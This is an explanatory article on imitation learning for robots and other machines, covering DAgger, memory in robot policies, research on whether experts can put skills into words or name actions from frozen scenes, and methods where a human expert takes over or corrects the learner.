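### Mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains why DAgger helps here. It considers an expert who knows something that the learner can only infer from experience. In its simplest example, one of five levers is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner sees only which levers were pulled and a noisy signal of "right" or "wrong" after each pull.

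In the demonstrations, the expert's choice of lever is strong evidence of which lever is correct. A cloned learner still treats the pulls in its history as evidence, even when they are its own guesses. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is accurate 80% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and sees "wrong".

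- If the learner treats the pull as its own guess, only the signal counts. The chance that this lever is correct falls from 20% to about 6%.
- If it treats the pull as the expert's, the weight for this lever is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and the weight for each of the other four is 0.025 × 0.8, or 0.02. The chance that this lever is correct rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

The learner has just received evidence against the lever, yet it has become much more confident that the lever is right. Each further pull makes it more confident. When cloning failed, Swamy and colleagues found that the learner kept pulling its first lever, so it was right in only one episode out of five, even after 2,000 pulls.

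DAgger avoids this because the expert labels histories that contain the learner's own guesses, so the learner learns that those guesses are not evidence of which lever is right. Swamy and colleagues prove that such methods can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes can be undone. They also tested a simulated runner whose expert knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Adding five steps of history made the runner trained by cloning perform worse, but did not cause a similar decline in the one trained with DAgger.

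Researchers disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that some earlier work rejected causal confusion as an explanation and attributed the problem to covariate shift driven by feedback. Under either explanation, the problem remains unsolved, according to the paper. Each instance has so far needed its own fix, and the general remedy is to query the expert online, which is resource-intensive. If the expert is human, this also means asking them again which action is right in a given state, which people find difficult to answer.

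### Robots with longer memories

Recent robot policies commit to several actions at a time and model whole distributions, so they fail differently from older ones. Torne and colleagues found that older policies trained by regression repeated themselves more than the expert did, while the actions of diffusion policies depended too little on what they had just done. Training the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones largely corrected this. On four real tasks that required memory, such as counting scoops, policies trained this way had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies that received the history without the extra training scored close to zero on three of the four tasks.

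Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the remaining trouble to poor coverage of possible histories. If 20 moments in a task could each go one of two ways, the task would have more than a million possible histories, and a hundred demonstrations would show very few of them. The researchers tested this with a simulated robot that had to enter a seven-digit code. They trained its network to report how many buttons it had pressed so far, which was what it needed to remember. The reports became more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success in entering the code fell from 56% to 19%.

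One solution is to keep only a few key frames, such as the moment when a drawer opens, chosen by a model that understands images and text. Many different histories then give the policy similar inputs. Across four real tasks, this method succeeded in 53.6% of trials on average, compared with 14.4% for policies given only the current frame, 12.8% for those given evenly spaced past frames, and 31.8% for those trained to reconstruct past actions. Training to reconstruct past actions didn't help at all when the robot had to search drawers for a key, because its arm pulls away from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed.

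Agarwal and colleagues dispute that plain history is so fragile. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories often work well with a suitable network and enough data. With 24 demonstrations of the pushing task, long histories did worse than short ones, but with 48 or more they did better. When policies with long histories failed, it was usually because they handled the block poorly. Those that completed the movements mostly remembered which side the block had come from. On a real robot that had to scoop marshmallows exactly twice, plain history had a high success rate after 100 demonstrations, while Sobol Mark and colleagues had got only 25% on a similar task with a different robot.

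More data may not be enough. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a toy task that requires remembering a goal shown only once. Success fell as the task grew longer, and seemed to level off even with more demonstrations. In their robot tasks, a policy that received every past frame never succeeded. They use a large model during training to mark what is worth remembering, and train a small network to retain it. Memory is clearly useful for robots, but there is still no standard way to provide it.

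### What the learner lacks and what the labeller lacks

All these methods address what the learner can't see, but the labeller may be missing information too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert can observe from those that the expert can't observe either, and classes the problem studied by Swamy and colleagues as one where the expert sees everything relevant. A person who labels single frames sees less, because facts they would know while flying are hidden from them as well as from the learner.

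The tree example shows how the two gaps combine. Assume that a short clip is enough to tell which way the pilot would turn, and that the labeller always gives the most likely answer.

| What the labeller sees | What the learner sees | Highest possible agreement with the pilot in control |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | One frame | 70% |
| A clip | One frame | 70% |
| One frame | The history | 70% |
| A clip | The history | 100% |

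Showing the labeller a clip makes the labels correct, but a learner that sees one frame still can't tell which label applies. Giving only the learner a history doesn't help either, because a labeller who sees one frame answers "left" every time, and the learner copies it. When both have the history, 100% accuracy is possible but not guaranteed, because the learner may still become a copycat that repeats the previous action.

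A clip can also lack information the labeller needs. Some of the drawer searches took up to 90 seconds, so a ten-second clip could leave out which drawers the robot had already opened. Video may not show what touch would reveal. Gao and colleagues note that a closed gripper doesn't prove that the robot has a secure hold on an object. When the learner has been in control, the clip shows what the learner was doing, but the expert had no earlier plan to recover from it. The labeller has to decide whether to continue what the learner was doing or change course.

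Missing history can't explain every bad label. The people who relabelled their own robot-arm runs did poorly even with video, which gave them far more context than a single frame.

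## How much of a skill can an expert put into words?

Advocates of comparisons often say that skill is intuitive, so an expert can't report the knowledge behind it. Experiments have tested several versions of this psychological claim. The results depend heavily on what people had to report. Someone may be unable to state a general rule, to give the true reason for a choice, or to describe a movement they have just made. Of these, only the description of a movement resembles the label that DAgger requires.

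### What Polanyi claimed

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* (2020), an essay on the idea, points out that this defines tacit knowledge only negatively, as whatever a person knows but can't tell, in a sense of "tell" that still needs explaining.

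Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that a cyclist can stay upright with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they do it. Since the cyclist does coordinate the right muscles, Polanyi concluded that they know these movements but can't say what they are. They can't say because they attend to the ride while relying on the movements, and nobody can fully attend to something while relying on it in this way. For example, a batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

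This account would fit the drone pilot who turned too far. In flight, a pilot attends to the gap between the trees and uses the stick without thinking about it. If the drone doesn't respond, the pilot has to think about the stick's position, which might make the commands worse, apart from any effect of losing feedback. The drone experiments could not separate the two effects.

Polanyi's claim is weaker than the popular version. Tacit knowledge can be conscious. A skier can be intensely aware of controlling every part of the body and still be unable to say how they keep their balance. Tacit knowledge can also be made explicit later. A researcher who studies a cyclist's motions may identify some of them, and Polanyi saw no contradiction in this, because the cyclist could ride before anyone had found out how. But he thought such analysis was always incomplete, since a learner who has practised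 all the pieces must still discover how to combine them.

According to Polanyi, recognising a face also relies on knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. A witness's description will usually fit millions of people. The British police therefore used a file of 550 facial features on slides, from which the witness picked the eyes, lips and chin closest to those they remembered. These choices drew on knowledge that the witness could not have described, although the finished picture was still only one clue among others. Advocates of comparisons hope that asking an expert to choose between two actions will likewise draw on knowledge the expert cannot describe.

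### Typists who can't place the keys

Typing is convenient for testing such claims because researchers know where every key is. *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013) reports four experiments. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013) describes two of them. In one, 100 people typed an average of 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy. They then had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a drawing of a blank keyboard, and on average placed only 15 correctly.

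Filling in a whole keyboard is an odd task, since nobody needs to recall the complete layout at once to type. When people located one given letter at a time, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 57% on the blank keyboard. The form of the question therefore explains a good part of the failure, but 79% is still well below 94%.

Typing, at least, does not seem to fit the common theory that people learn a skill consciously and lose sight of the details with practice. In one experiment, 24 skilled typists learned the Dvorak keyboard, which puts the letters in different places. Once reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, although they had learned it recently. If the knowledge was never explicit, asking a less experienced typist won't recover it.

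Typists can report more if they are allowed to move. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), people judged the direction from one key to another. Some imagined the keyboard, some looked at it, and some typed the two letters first. Those who only imagined it made larger errors and took longer than either other group. The people who relabelled their own robot-arm runs with a mouse lacked this help because they could not repeat the practised thumb movement.

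### Running a factory without knowing its rule

In the best-known laboratory test, people manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, they choose how many workers to employ and see how much sugar the factory produces. The aim is to keep output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the formula behind it:

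new output = 2 × workforce − previous output

The workforce is measured in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, both on a scale from 1 to 12. On about two thirds of turns, the computer also moves the output up or down by one unit.

Suppose the last output was 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers. Without the random changes, output rises to 2 × 9 − 6, or 12,000 tons. If the manager keeps the same 900 workers, output falls back to 6,000 on the next turn and then returns to 12,000. A manager who wants steady production has to take the last output into account, but the screen doesn't show this.

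Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, report three experiments in which people controlled simulated systems. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control if people also talked through the task as they worked, but talking alone improved neither. People who controlled the systems better tended to answer the questions worse. Many psychologists took these results as evidence of two separate kinds of learning.

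Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the last finding. The factory has 144 combinations of previous output and workforce. A good manager soon gets close to the target and stays there, so they see only a few of these combinations, while a poor manager sees many more. The questions covered the whole range, which favoured poor managers. In new experiments, good managers did see fewer combinations, and people who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly, although this depended on the conditions. A careful drone pilot may likewise have little to say about a drone that is about to hit a tree, because they have rarely been in that situation.

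The written questions also differed from the task itself. A typical question gave the last output and the next workforce, and people had to predict the resulting output. To run the factory, they had to decide each turn how many workers to hire given the current output, and they answered with a number. Controlling the sugar factory therefore consists of naming an action for a state, and people got better at this with practice while remaining poor at predicting the action's effects.

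Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, attribute this ability to a kind of look-up table, in which people store responses that worked in particular situations. Someone with such a table can name an action in a familiar situation without knowing a rule. The table would help less in the unfamiliar situations that a poorly trained learner gets into. People in the factory task also saw the result of each choice before making the next, whereas a person labelling states does not.

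Other critics have questioned such tests of awareness more generally. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses how hard it is to establish whether knowledge of the sugar factory is explicit. In a 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that a fair test has to ask about the information that guides people's behaviour, be sensitive enough to detect what they know, and come before they have had time to forget it. Much of the evidence for unconscious influences did not meet this standard. A questionnaire about predictions, given after the task, is open to the same objection.

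### Wrong reasons for real choices

People also make mistakes about why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

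The paper also describes an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. If they were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Most then solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped. Some people had first seen a different hint, which Maier had shown to be useless, and all of them credited that hint.

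Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour usually rely on general beliefs about causes. The explanation is right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. They said they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Critics objected to some of the statistics in this line of research, and a reanalysis of one related study found that people did have some access to their reasons. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued the work.

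Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the divide over introspection. Ericsson and Simon argued that verbal reports can be good evidence if people say aloud what is on their minds while they work. Such reports express what people are already attending to. People who are asked about causes, or asked much later, have to infer or reconstruct an answer instead. A pilot who thinks aloud might therefore reliably say "there's a gap on the left", but may never think about the angle of the stick.

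These mistakes matter less for a machine that learns from people, because an engineer can use an expert's choices even if the expert's explanations are false. Maier's participants were wrong about where their idea came from, but they could have told anyone what to do with the cords. The stockings experiment shows a different problem, because the choice itself depended on something irrelevant.

### What surgeons leave out

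Experts who teach often leave out much of what they know. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) recorded three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared each lesson with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with surgeons. The interviews used cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks about each action, each decision and the conditions for it.

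On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 73% of the decisions and 71% of the clinical knowledge. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions.

The three experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% when an interviewer prompted them, so they could put much of the omitted knowledge into words when asked about it. The list of steps itself came from interviews, which means each step had been described by at least one surgeon. So these figures don't support the claim, sometimes made, that the missing knowledge can't be put into words. But if no surgeon can describe how hard to press on the skin, that would be missing from the list too, and would not be counted as an omission.

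Knowledge recovered in this way also seems to help learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) interviewed six trauma surgeons about the same operation and wrote a course based on their answers. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to this course or the usual one. When performing the operation on a model, those on the new course scored 17.75 out of 19, and those on the usual course scored 15.14. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new course because the researchers wrote both the course and the scoring checklist from the same interviews. The two groups also had different instructors.

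### A skill taught in one minute

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as soon as they hatch. Professional sexers do this by looking at a tiny bump inside the chick's vent for about half a second, and they are right more than 98% of the time. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. Chick sexing has become a standard example of a skill that nobody can explain.

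Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the important area in a set of pictures. The researchers worked out the rule from the areas he circled, noticing that the bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

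They then wrote a one-page instruction that took about a minute to read. Novices judged 60.5% of 18 pictures correctly before reading it and 84% afterwards. A second group judged the pictures twice without instruction, and its score fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. After instruction, the novices also made largely the same mistakes as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

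A minute of reading did not make the novices professionals, even though they scored higher on the pictures. The pictures over-represented rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how often each type occurs, the gap narrowed, with professionals at 84% and instructed novices at 90%. The professionals had also never worked from pictures. With a live chick, they can press on the bump to see its shape more clearly, but the novices never had to handle one. Still, much of the visual part of the skill turned out to be easy to state, even though schools had trained sexers for decades without such diagrams.

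A professional chick sexer who can't explain the difference between males and females can still label each chick "male" or "female", at a rate of a thousand an hour.

### From asking for rules to recording behaviour

The same difficulty held back an earlier generation of AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules. An engineer would interview a specialist, write down the specialist's rules, test them on real cases, and go back to the specialist with the cases where they failed. This was so slow that researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

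One way to avoid this problem was to learn the rules from examples. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two approaches for diagnosing soybean diseases. A program derived rules from diagnosed plants, and these rules identified diseases more accurately than those a specialist had supplied. The program needed the correct diagnosis for each example, but nobody had to explain how to reach it.

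Donald Michie, Claude Sammut and their co-workers applied this idea to physical skill. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), by Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, a flight simulator logged a person's actions as they flew. An induction program, which derives general rules from examples, turned the log into a decision tree, so the researchers never had to ask the pilot for a rule. Such a tree might test whether the plane is below a certain height, then whether its nose is too low, and end in a position for the stick. The researchers ran the tree as an autopilot that had to follow a strict flight plan.

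This was an early form of behavioural cloning and shared its weaknesses. Autopilots of this kind could complete a flight, but they coped poorly with disturbances, and people found their rules hard to understand. With DAgger, researchers went back to questioning the expert, but they asked only for single actions instead of the rules that builders of expert systems had wanted.

Interviews are also still used. Militello (2026) reports that people in many fields have used and adapted a simplified form of cognitive task analysis since its publication in 1998. Specialists who write rubrics for grading language models similarly have to turn their judgement into stated criteria.

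### Can someone name an action without knowing the rule?

A rule has to cover every situation, whereas a label covers only one. The sugar factory and the chick sexers show that people can give good answers case by case even when they can't say what the answers have in common. So if an expert can't state a rule, that alone isn't evidence that they can't name an action.

In both of these tasks, however, people practise giving the answer that a researcher wants to record. The factory manager chooses one of 12 workforce sizes, and the sexer chooses between two trays. A drone pilot instead practises flying, and the angle of the stick is one of the details that Polanyi thought people rely on without being able to describe. Typists, too, are worse at saying where a key is than at hitting it.

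The claim that skill is intuitive is a better reason to avoid asking experts for joystick angles than to avoid asking them for diagnoses. Even with a joystick, an expert may be able to say which way to turn, though not how far.

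## Can an expert name a good move from a frozen scene?

Many chess players solve positions printed in newspapers for fun, so people can sometimes name a good action from a frozen scene. Yet drivers who change lanes every day can fail at a similar task. Experiments with chess players, handball players, drivers and people running simulated systems help explain the difference.

### The first move that comes to mind

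Chess psychologists have long studied how players choose moves in stopped games. *Thought and choice in chess* (De Groot, 1978) describes sessions from 1938 to 1943 in which players saw an unfamiliar position from a real game and thought aloud while choosing a move. De Groot concluded that the world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

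Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions and recorded the first move each player mentioned in each position, even if the player went on to choose another. The positions came from games that panels of grandmasters had analysed, awarding points to the moves they considered playable. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, reports that only 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) had points, but 41 of the 64 first moves (64%) did. Random choices would have produced about ten such moves.

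Random legal moves are a weak standard because many of them give away a piece. Also, 23 of the 64 first moves earned no points. If a program learned from these answers, more than a third of its training labels would be moves the grandmasters did not consider playable.

The experiment tested an idea that Klein had formed from interviews with fire commanders. They had made most of their decisions in less than a minute, and said they had not compared any options. According to Klein, an experienced commander recognises the type of situation, and a typical response comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out, repairs any flaws, and considers another response only if the repair fails. The interviews alone are weak evidence because people can be wrong about how they reach decisions, as the stockings experiment showed. The chess result is stronger evidence because it depends on the moves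 rather than on the players' beliefs about their own thinking. If Klein is right, experts name actions more naturally than they compare them, at least in situations they recognise.

Weaker players may benefit less from their first idea. In 2022, Medvegy and colleagues found that move quality fell from the first move a player named to the second and third. Their 34 players included grandmasters, who averaged about 2,500 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, gave the same four positions to 92 players with an average rating below 2,000. Each player had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to add others, and four minutes to settle on the best. Their first moves were not reliably better than their later ones.

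For labelling, the quality of the named move matters more than whether it beats the player's second idea. But the players kept their first move as their final choice in only 37% of cases, so a label would often depend on how long the expert had to think. The figure was 28% in tactical positions, where immediate threats decide the game, and 47% in strategic ones, which leave more room for long-term plans. The players also disagreed with one another, and together they proposed between 11 and 19 different moves as the best in each position. So even in chess, skilled people don't always supply the single, unambiguous action that descriptions of DAgger commonly assume.

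### Naming a pass in handball

In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) showed handball players a video of an attack, stopped it, and had them name options for what to do next. Earlier options tended to be better than later ones. About 60% of the players kept their first option as their final decision, and players who named one or two options chose correctly more often than those who named five or six. A scene with an obvious answer may simply produce a short list, so this doesn't prove that a long list leads to a worse choice.

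*When to blink and when to think* reports a similar pattern in 54 handball players of differing skill. Players who preferred to decide intuitively made faster and better choices than those who preferred to deliberate, and experts were the most intuitive. The researchers did not assign players to either style, so expertise may explain both the preference and the better choices.

Players who watch a video up to the moment it stops have an advantage over someone who labels a single frame, because they have seen who was running where. They can also answer with the name of a whole action, such as a shot or a pass to the wing. A spoken answer leaves out the timing, direction and force that a player must get right to carry out the action.

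There is some evidence that such answers miss part of what experts can do. Travassos, Araujo and colleagues (2013), in *Expertise effects on decision-making in sport are constrained by requisite response behaviours*, combined 111 effect sizes from studies with 882 expert and non-expert participants. The gap between experts and non-experts was clearer when people performed the sporting action than when they responded in other ways, and it was also clearer in the real setting of the sport. If experts stand out less when they answer in words or press a button, those answers probably reflect less of their expertise.

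This is less damaging to state labelling than it may seem. The measures included the speed and accuracy of movements, and an expert may carry out an action better than a novice even when both would choose the same one. A small gap between experts and novices also doesn't mean that experts answer badly, because novices may answer well too. An engineer collecting labels needs to know how often the expert is right, which a comparison with novices doesn't measure.

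### Changing lanes in the dark

People can fail to produce a steering movement they make every day. To change lanes, a driver turns the wheel towards the new lane and then turns it the other way to straighten the car. In 2002, Wallis, Chatziastros and Bülthoff asked people to do this in a driving simulator without seeing the road. The drivers turned towards the new lane but left out the return movement, so the simulated car continued at an angle and ran off the road. *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control* (Xu, 2016) describes this experiment and later ones from the same laboratory.

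Drivers who couldn't see the road could still take a bend, which requires a turn in only one direction. But they produced only two of the three phases needed to steer around an obstacle and back into the original lane. Cloete and Wallis suggested that people think of the wheel as sliding the car sideways, when it actually changes the car's heading. If the wheel did slide the car sideways, drivers would only need to centre it once the car had reached the new lane.

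Xu then tried the same task in a real car. The 17 participants had all largely left out the return movement in the simulator. They drove at about 45 kilometres per hour on a test site while shutter glasses blocked their view and an experimenter worked the pedals. Xu calculated how much of the initial change of heading each driver undid:

return ratio = (largest heading − final heading) / largest heading

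A car that swings out to 10 degrees scores 1 if it ends up straight and 0.2 if it ends up at 8 degrees. When the drivers couldn't see the road, they averaged 0.16 in the simulator and 1.06 in the real car. They averaged 1.07 in the real car when they could see, and 0.31 when they returned to the simulator without a view.

The drivers were therefore able to make the return movement, but only when something in the moving car prompted it. Xu suggests that they expected to feel a push in one direction and then in the other. An earlier simulator that tilted and rotated had not helped, perhaps because it could not reproduce the sideways force of a real turn. Even with that force, the drivers were less consistent when they could not see. The standard deviation of the return ratio across attempts was 0.46, against 0.18 when they could see, and they sometimes turned back too far and sometimes not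 far enough.

The lane-change experiments are better evidence about producing a series of movements without feedback than about labelling single frames. Someone who labels a recorded drive with a steering wheel also sits still, and so feels no push to prompt the second movement, but they can see the road. In a simulator, brief glimpses of the road were enough to restore normal steering. A driver who sees a frame of the car crossing the line at an angle can probably tell that it needs to straighten up.

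### Situations a person has met before

DAgger also asks for labels in states that the expert would not normally reach. Dienes and Fahey (1995), in *The role of specific instances in controlling a dynamic system*, tested how people answer in unfamiliar situations. Participants first ran the simulated sugar factory, then answered questions about single situations without seeing the results of their answers. For example, they had to say how many workers to employ next to reach the target of 9,000 tons if they had just employed 400 and the factory had produced 8,000 tons. The ideal workforce in hundreds is the average of the last output and the target in thousands of tons. Here that is 8.5, so either 800 or 900 workers would be a good answer.

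This is very close to state labelling. People did better than chance only in situations they had already met and handled correctly, where they tended to repeat their earlier response. Their experience of running the factory did not help them in new situations.

In a later test by Dienes and Fahey, 20 people ran the factory for 80 turns. They then answered correctly for 26% of the production levels they had met and 7% of those they had not. A random answer would succeed about one time in eight, if success means landing within 1,000 tons of the target at least two times out of three. Even 26% is low, but the participants were not experts after 80 turns. They had come close to the target on only 13 of their last 40 turns.

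How well people did in a familiar situation did not depend on whether they recognised it. Asking labellers to skip states that feel new might therefore discard good labels along with bad ones.

People can cope with new situations if they have found the rule. In the second of the 1995 experiments, 48 participants tried to keep a computer character, Ellis, at "polite" on a 12-step scale from "very rude" to "loving". For half of them, Ellis answered about two steps less friendly than the message they had just sent, and these people could also choose good responses in situations they had not met. For the other half, Ellis reacted in the same way to the message before that. This pattern is harder to notice, and people again relied on the situations they remembered.

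Participants who had learned from bar charts did no worse when an experimenter read the situations aloud, and vice versa. But the way people have to answer can make a difference. Dienes and Fahey cite a 1991 experiment by Dianne Berry in which people who had practised by speaking their responses could not use what they had learned when they had to type. The participants who taught the robot arm faced a similar change, from thumbstick to mouse.

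Chess players depend on familiarity too, despite their long practice. Merim Bilalić and colleagues found that players solved problems much better in positions from openings they played themselves than in those from other openings. The difference was about one standard deviation in skill, or about the gap between a grandmaster and a master.

### Four conditions for naming an action

These results suggest that an expert can name a good action from a stopped scene under four conditions:

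| Condition | Chess position | Stopped handball attack | Photograph of a skidding car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display contains the whole state | Nearly | Partly, if the expert sees the video before the stop | No, because speed, spin and grip are missing |
| Actions are few and have names | Yes | Yes for the choice between a pass and a shot, no for the throw | No |
| Exact size and timing matter little | Yes | No | No |
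| The expert normally meets such states | Yes, if the position resembles those in real games | Yes | Rarely |

A chess board shows almost everything a player needs to choose a move. It doesn't show whether the king has moved, which would rule out castling, or how often the same position has occurred, which can lead to a draw, but these facts seldom affect the best move. The positions Klein and colleagues used had 31 legal moves on average, and chess notation gives every move a name. A bishop ends up on the same square however quickly the player moves it, and the position doesn't change while the player thinks. A clock may limit the time available, but the player doesn't have to move at one exact moment.

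In the handball attack, whether an expert can name a useful move depends on what the robot has to learn. If it already has one controller for passing and another for shooting, "pass to the left wing" is the right kind of label for a policy that chooses between them. If the robot has to learn the throw itself, the label is almost useless, because it leaves out the force and the moment of release. Even the choice of pass may be good for only half a second, until a defender closes the gap.

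An ordinary driver shown a photograph of a skidding car would struggle to say how far to turn the wheel. The photograph may show that the car is at an angle to the road, but not whether it is starting to slide or already recovering. The driver may need to turn the wheel further in the first case and back in the second. A correction that is too large or lasts too long can send the car sliding the other way. Most drivers have also had little practice with skids. An instructor who teaches on a skid pad would know the situation well, but would still not know the car's speed and spin, and would still have to express a practised movement as a number.

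Many drivers still know to steer in the direction the back of the car is sliding, but not how far to turn the wheel. They can therefore name part of the action easily even here. Whether the conditions hold depends as much on the level of detail in the question as on the skill.

Of the four conditions, familiarity has the most direct support, because Dienes and Fahey tested the same people on old and new situations, with the same display and possible answers. No experiment described here isolates the effect of having few, named actions. Comparing chess with driving doesn't isolate it either, because they also differ in many other ways.

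Engineers can improve some of the conditions. They can show the expert a video and the vehicle's speed, or ask for one of five named manoeuvres instead of a wheel angle. They have less control over whether the states are familiar to the expert, especially in DAgger's early rounds, when the learner still performs poorly and strays furthest from anything the expert would do.

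## Does it help to let the expert take over or correct instead?

If people give poor labels while watching a machine rather than controlling it, an engineer can still train the machine on their actions but collect those actions differently. The expert can intervene by taking control, or give a relative correction, which indicates only the direction in which an action should change.

### Taking the wheel

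Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) so that people label states only while they are in control. When ordinary DAgger shares control with the expert, it chooses at random, at every time step, whose command the machine carries out. In the version they used for comparison, the probability of choosing the expert's command was 0.85 in the first round and about 0.44 in the fifth. A stretch of expert control therefore lasted an average of 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 steps, in the first round and only 1.8 steps in the fifth. When a driver's control switches on and off like this, the steering wheel can seem slow to respond, and people tend to overcorrect when they sense that they have only partial control.

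HG-DAgger replaces the random draws with the expert's judgement:

1. The expert performs the task, and behavioural cloning produces a first policy.
2. The learner's policy controls the machine while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges the situation unsafe, they take control and steer back to a safe one without interruption.
4. A computer records situations and actions during this stretch only.
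5. The expert hands control back, and the learner continues.
6. After a set number of runs, the algorithm retrains the policy on all the data, as in DAgger, and the next round begins.

The researchers tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, first in simulation and then with a real car and simulated obstacles. In the real car, a safety driver sat ready while a second person watched the simulated road and used an extra steering wheel and pedals. Turning the wheel took control from the learner, and pressing a button gave it back. All three methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels, and each added about 2,000 labels per round for five rounds.

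On the test drive, the car trained by cloning left the road six times, the one trained with DAgger once, and the one trained with HG-DAgger never. The first two each hit one obstacle, and the third hit none. Kelly and colleagues warn that these data are too few to be strong statistical evidence. Their rates per metre imply that each car drove only about a kilometre. Even if the HG-DAgger car left the road once per kilometre on average, like the DAgger car, it would have had a 37% chance of staying on the road for the whole test.

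In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds, when the car obeyed the expert less often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the car's apparent lag made the expert's labels worse, but they did not measure label quality.

An expert who takes over also has most of the history that a snapshot leaves out, because they have watched the learner get into trouble and are then following their own plan. The learner may still lack that history.

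The moment when an expert takes over is informative too. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks together and measured how much their outputs disagreed whenever the expert took over. They averaged this disagreement over the last quarter of the interventions to get a threshold. Simulated cars that started in situations where disagreement was below the threshold had 12 times fewer collisions per metre than cars that started above it.

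### When nobody steps in

HG-DAgger discards the data from when the learner acts on its own. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object in *Expert Intervention Learning* that this teaches the learner how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it. A car could copy every recovery perfectly and still keep drifting towards the wall, because nothing in its data marks the drift as a mistake.

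Their method, EIL, gives each action in each situation a score, with lower scores for better actions. A takeover sorts the recording into three parts, and each part limits the scores in its own way:

- While the expert leaves the learner alone, its actions count as good enough and must score below a fixed threshold.
- The learner's last actions before a takeover count as bad and must score above the threshold.
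- During the takeover, the expert's action must score lower than every alternative.

Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner by choosing among 64 short manoeuvres. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. HG-DAgger needed 223 samples of expert control to corner without collisions, while EIL needed 311. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved from side to side. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of how abruptly the steering changed, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. The researchers attribute the weaving to training data that consisted largely of abrupt recoveries.

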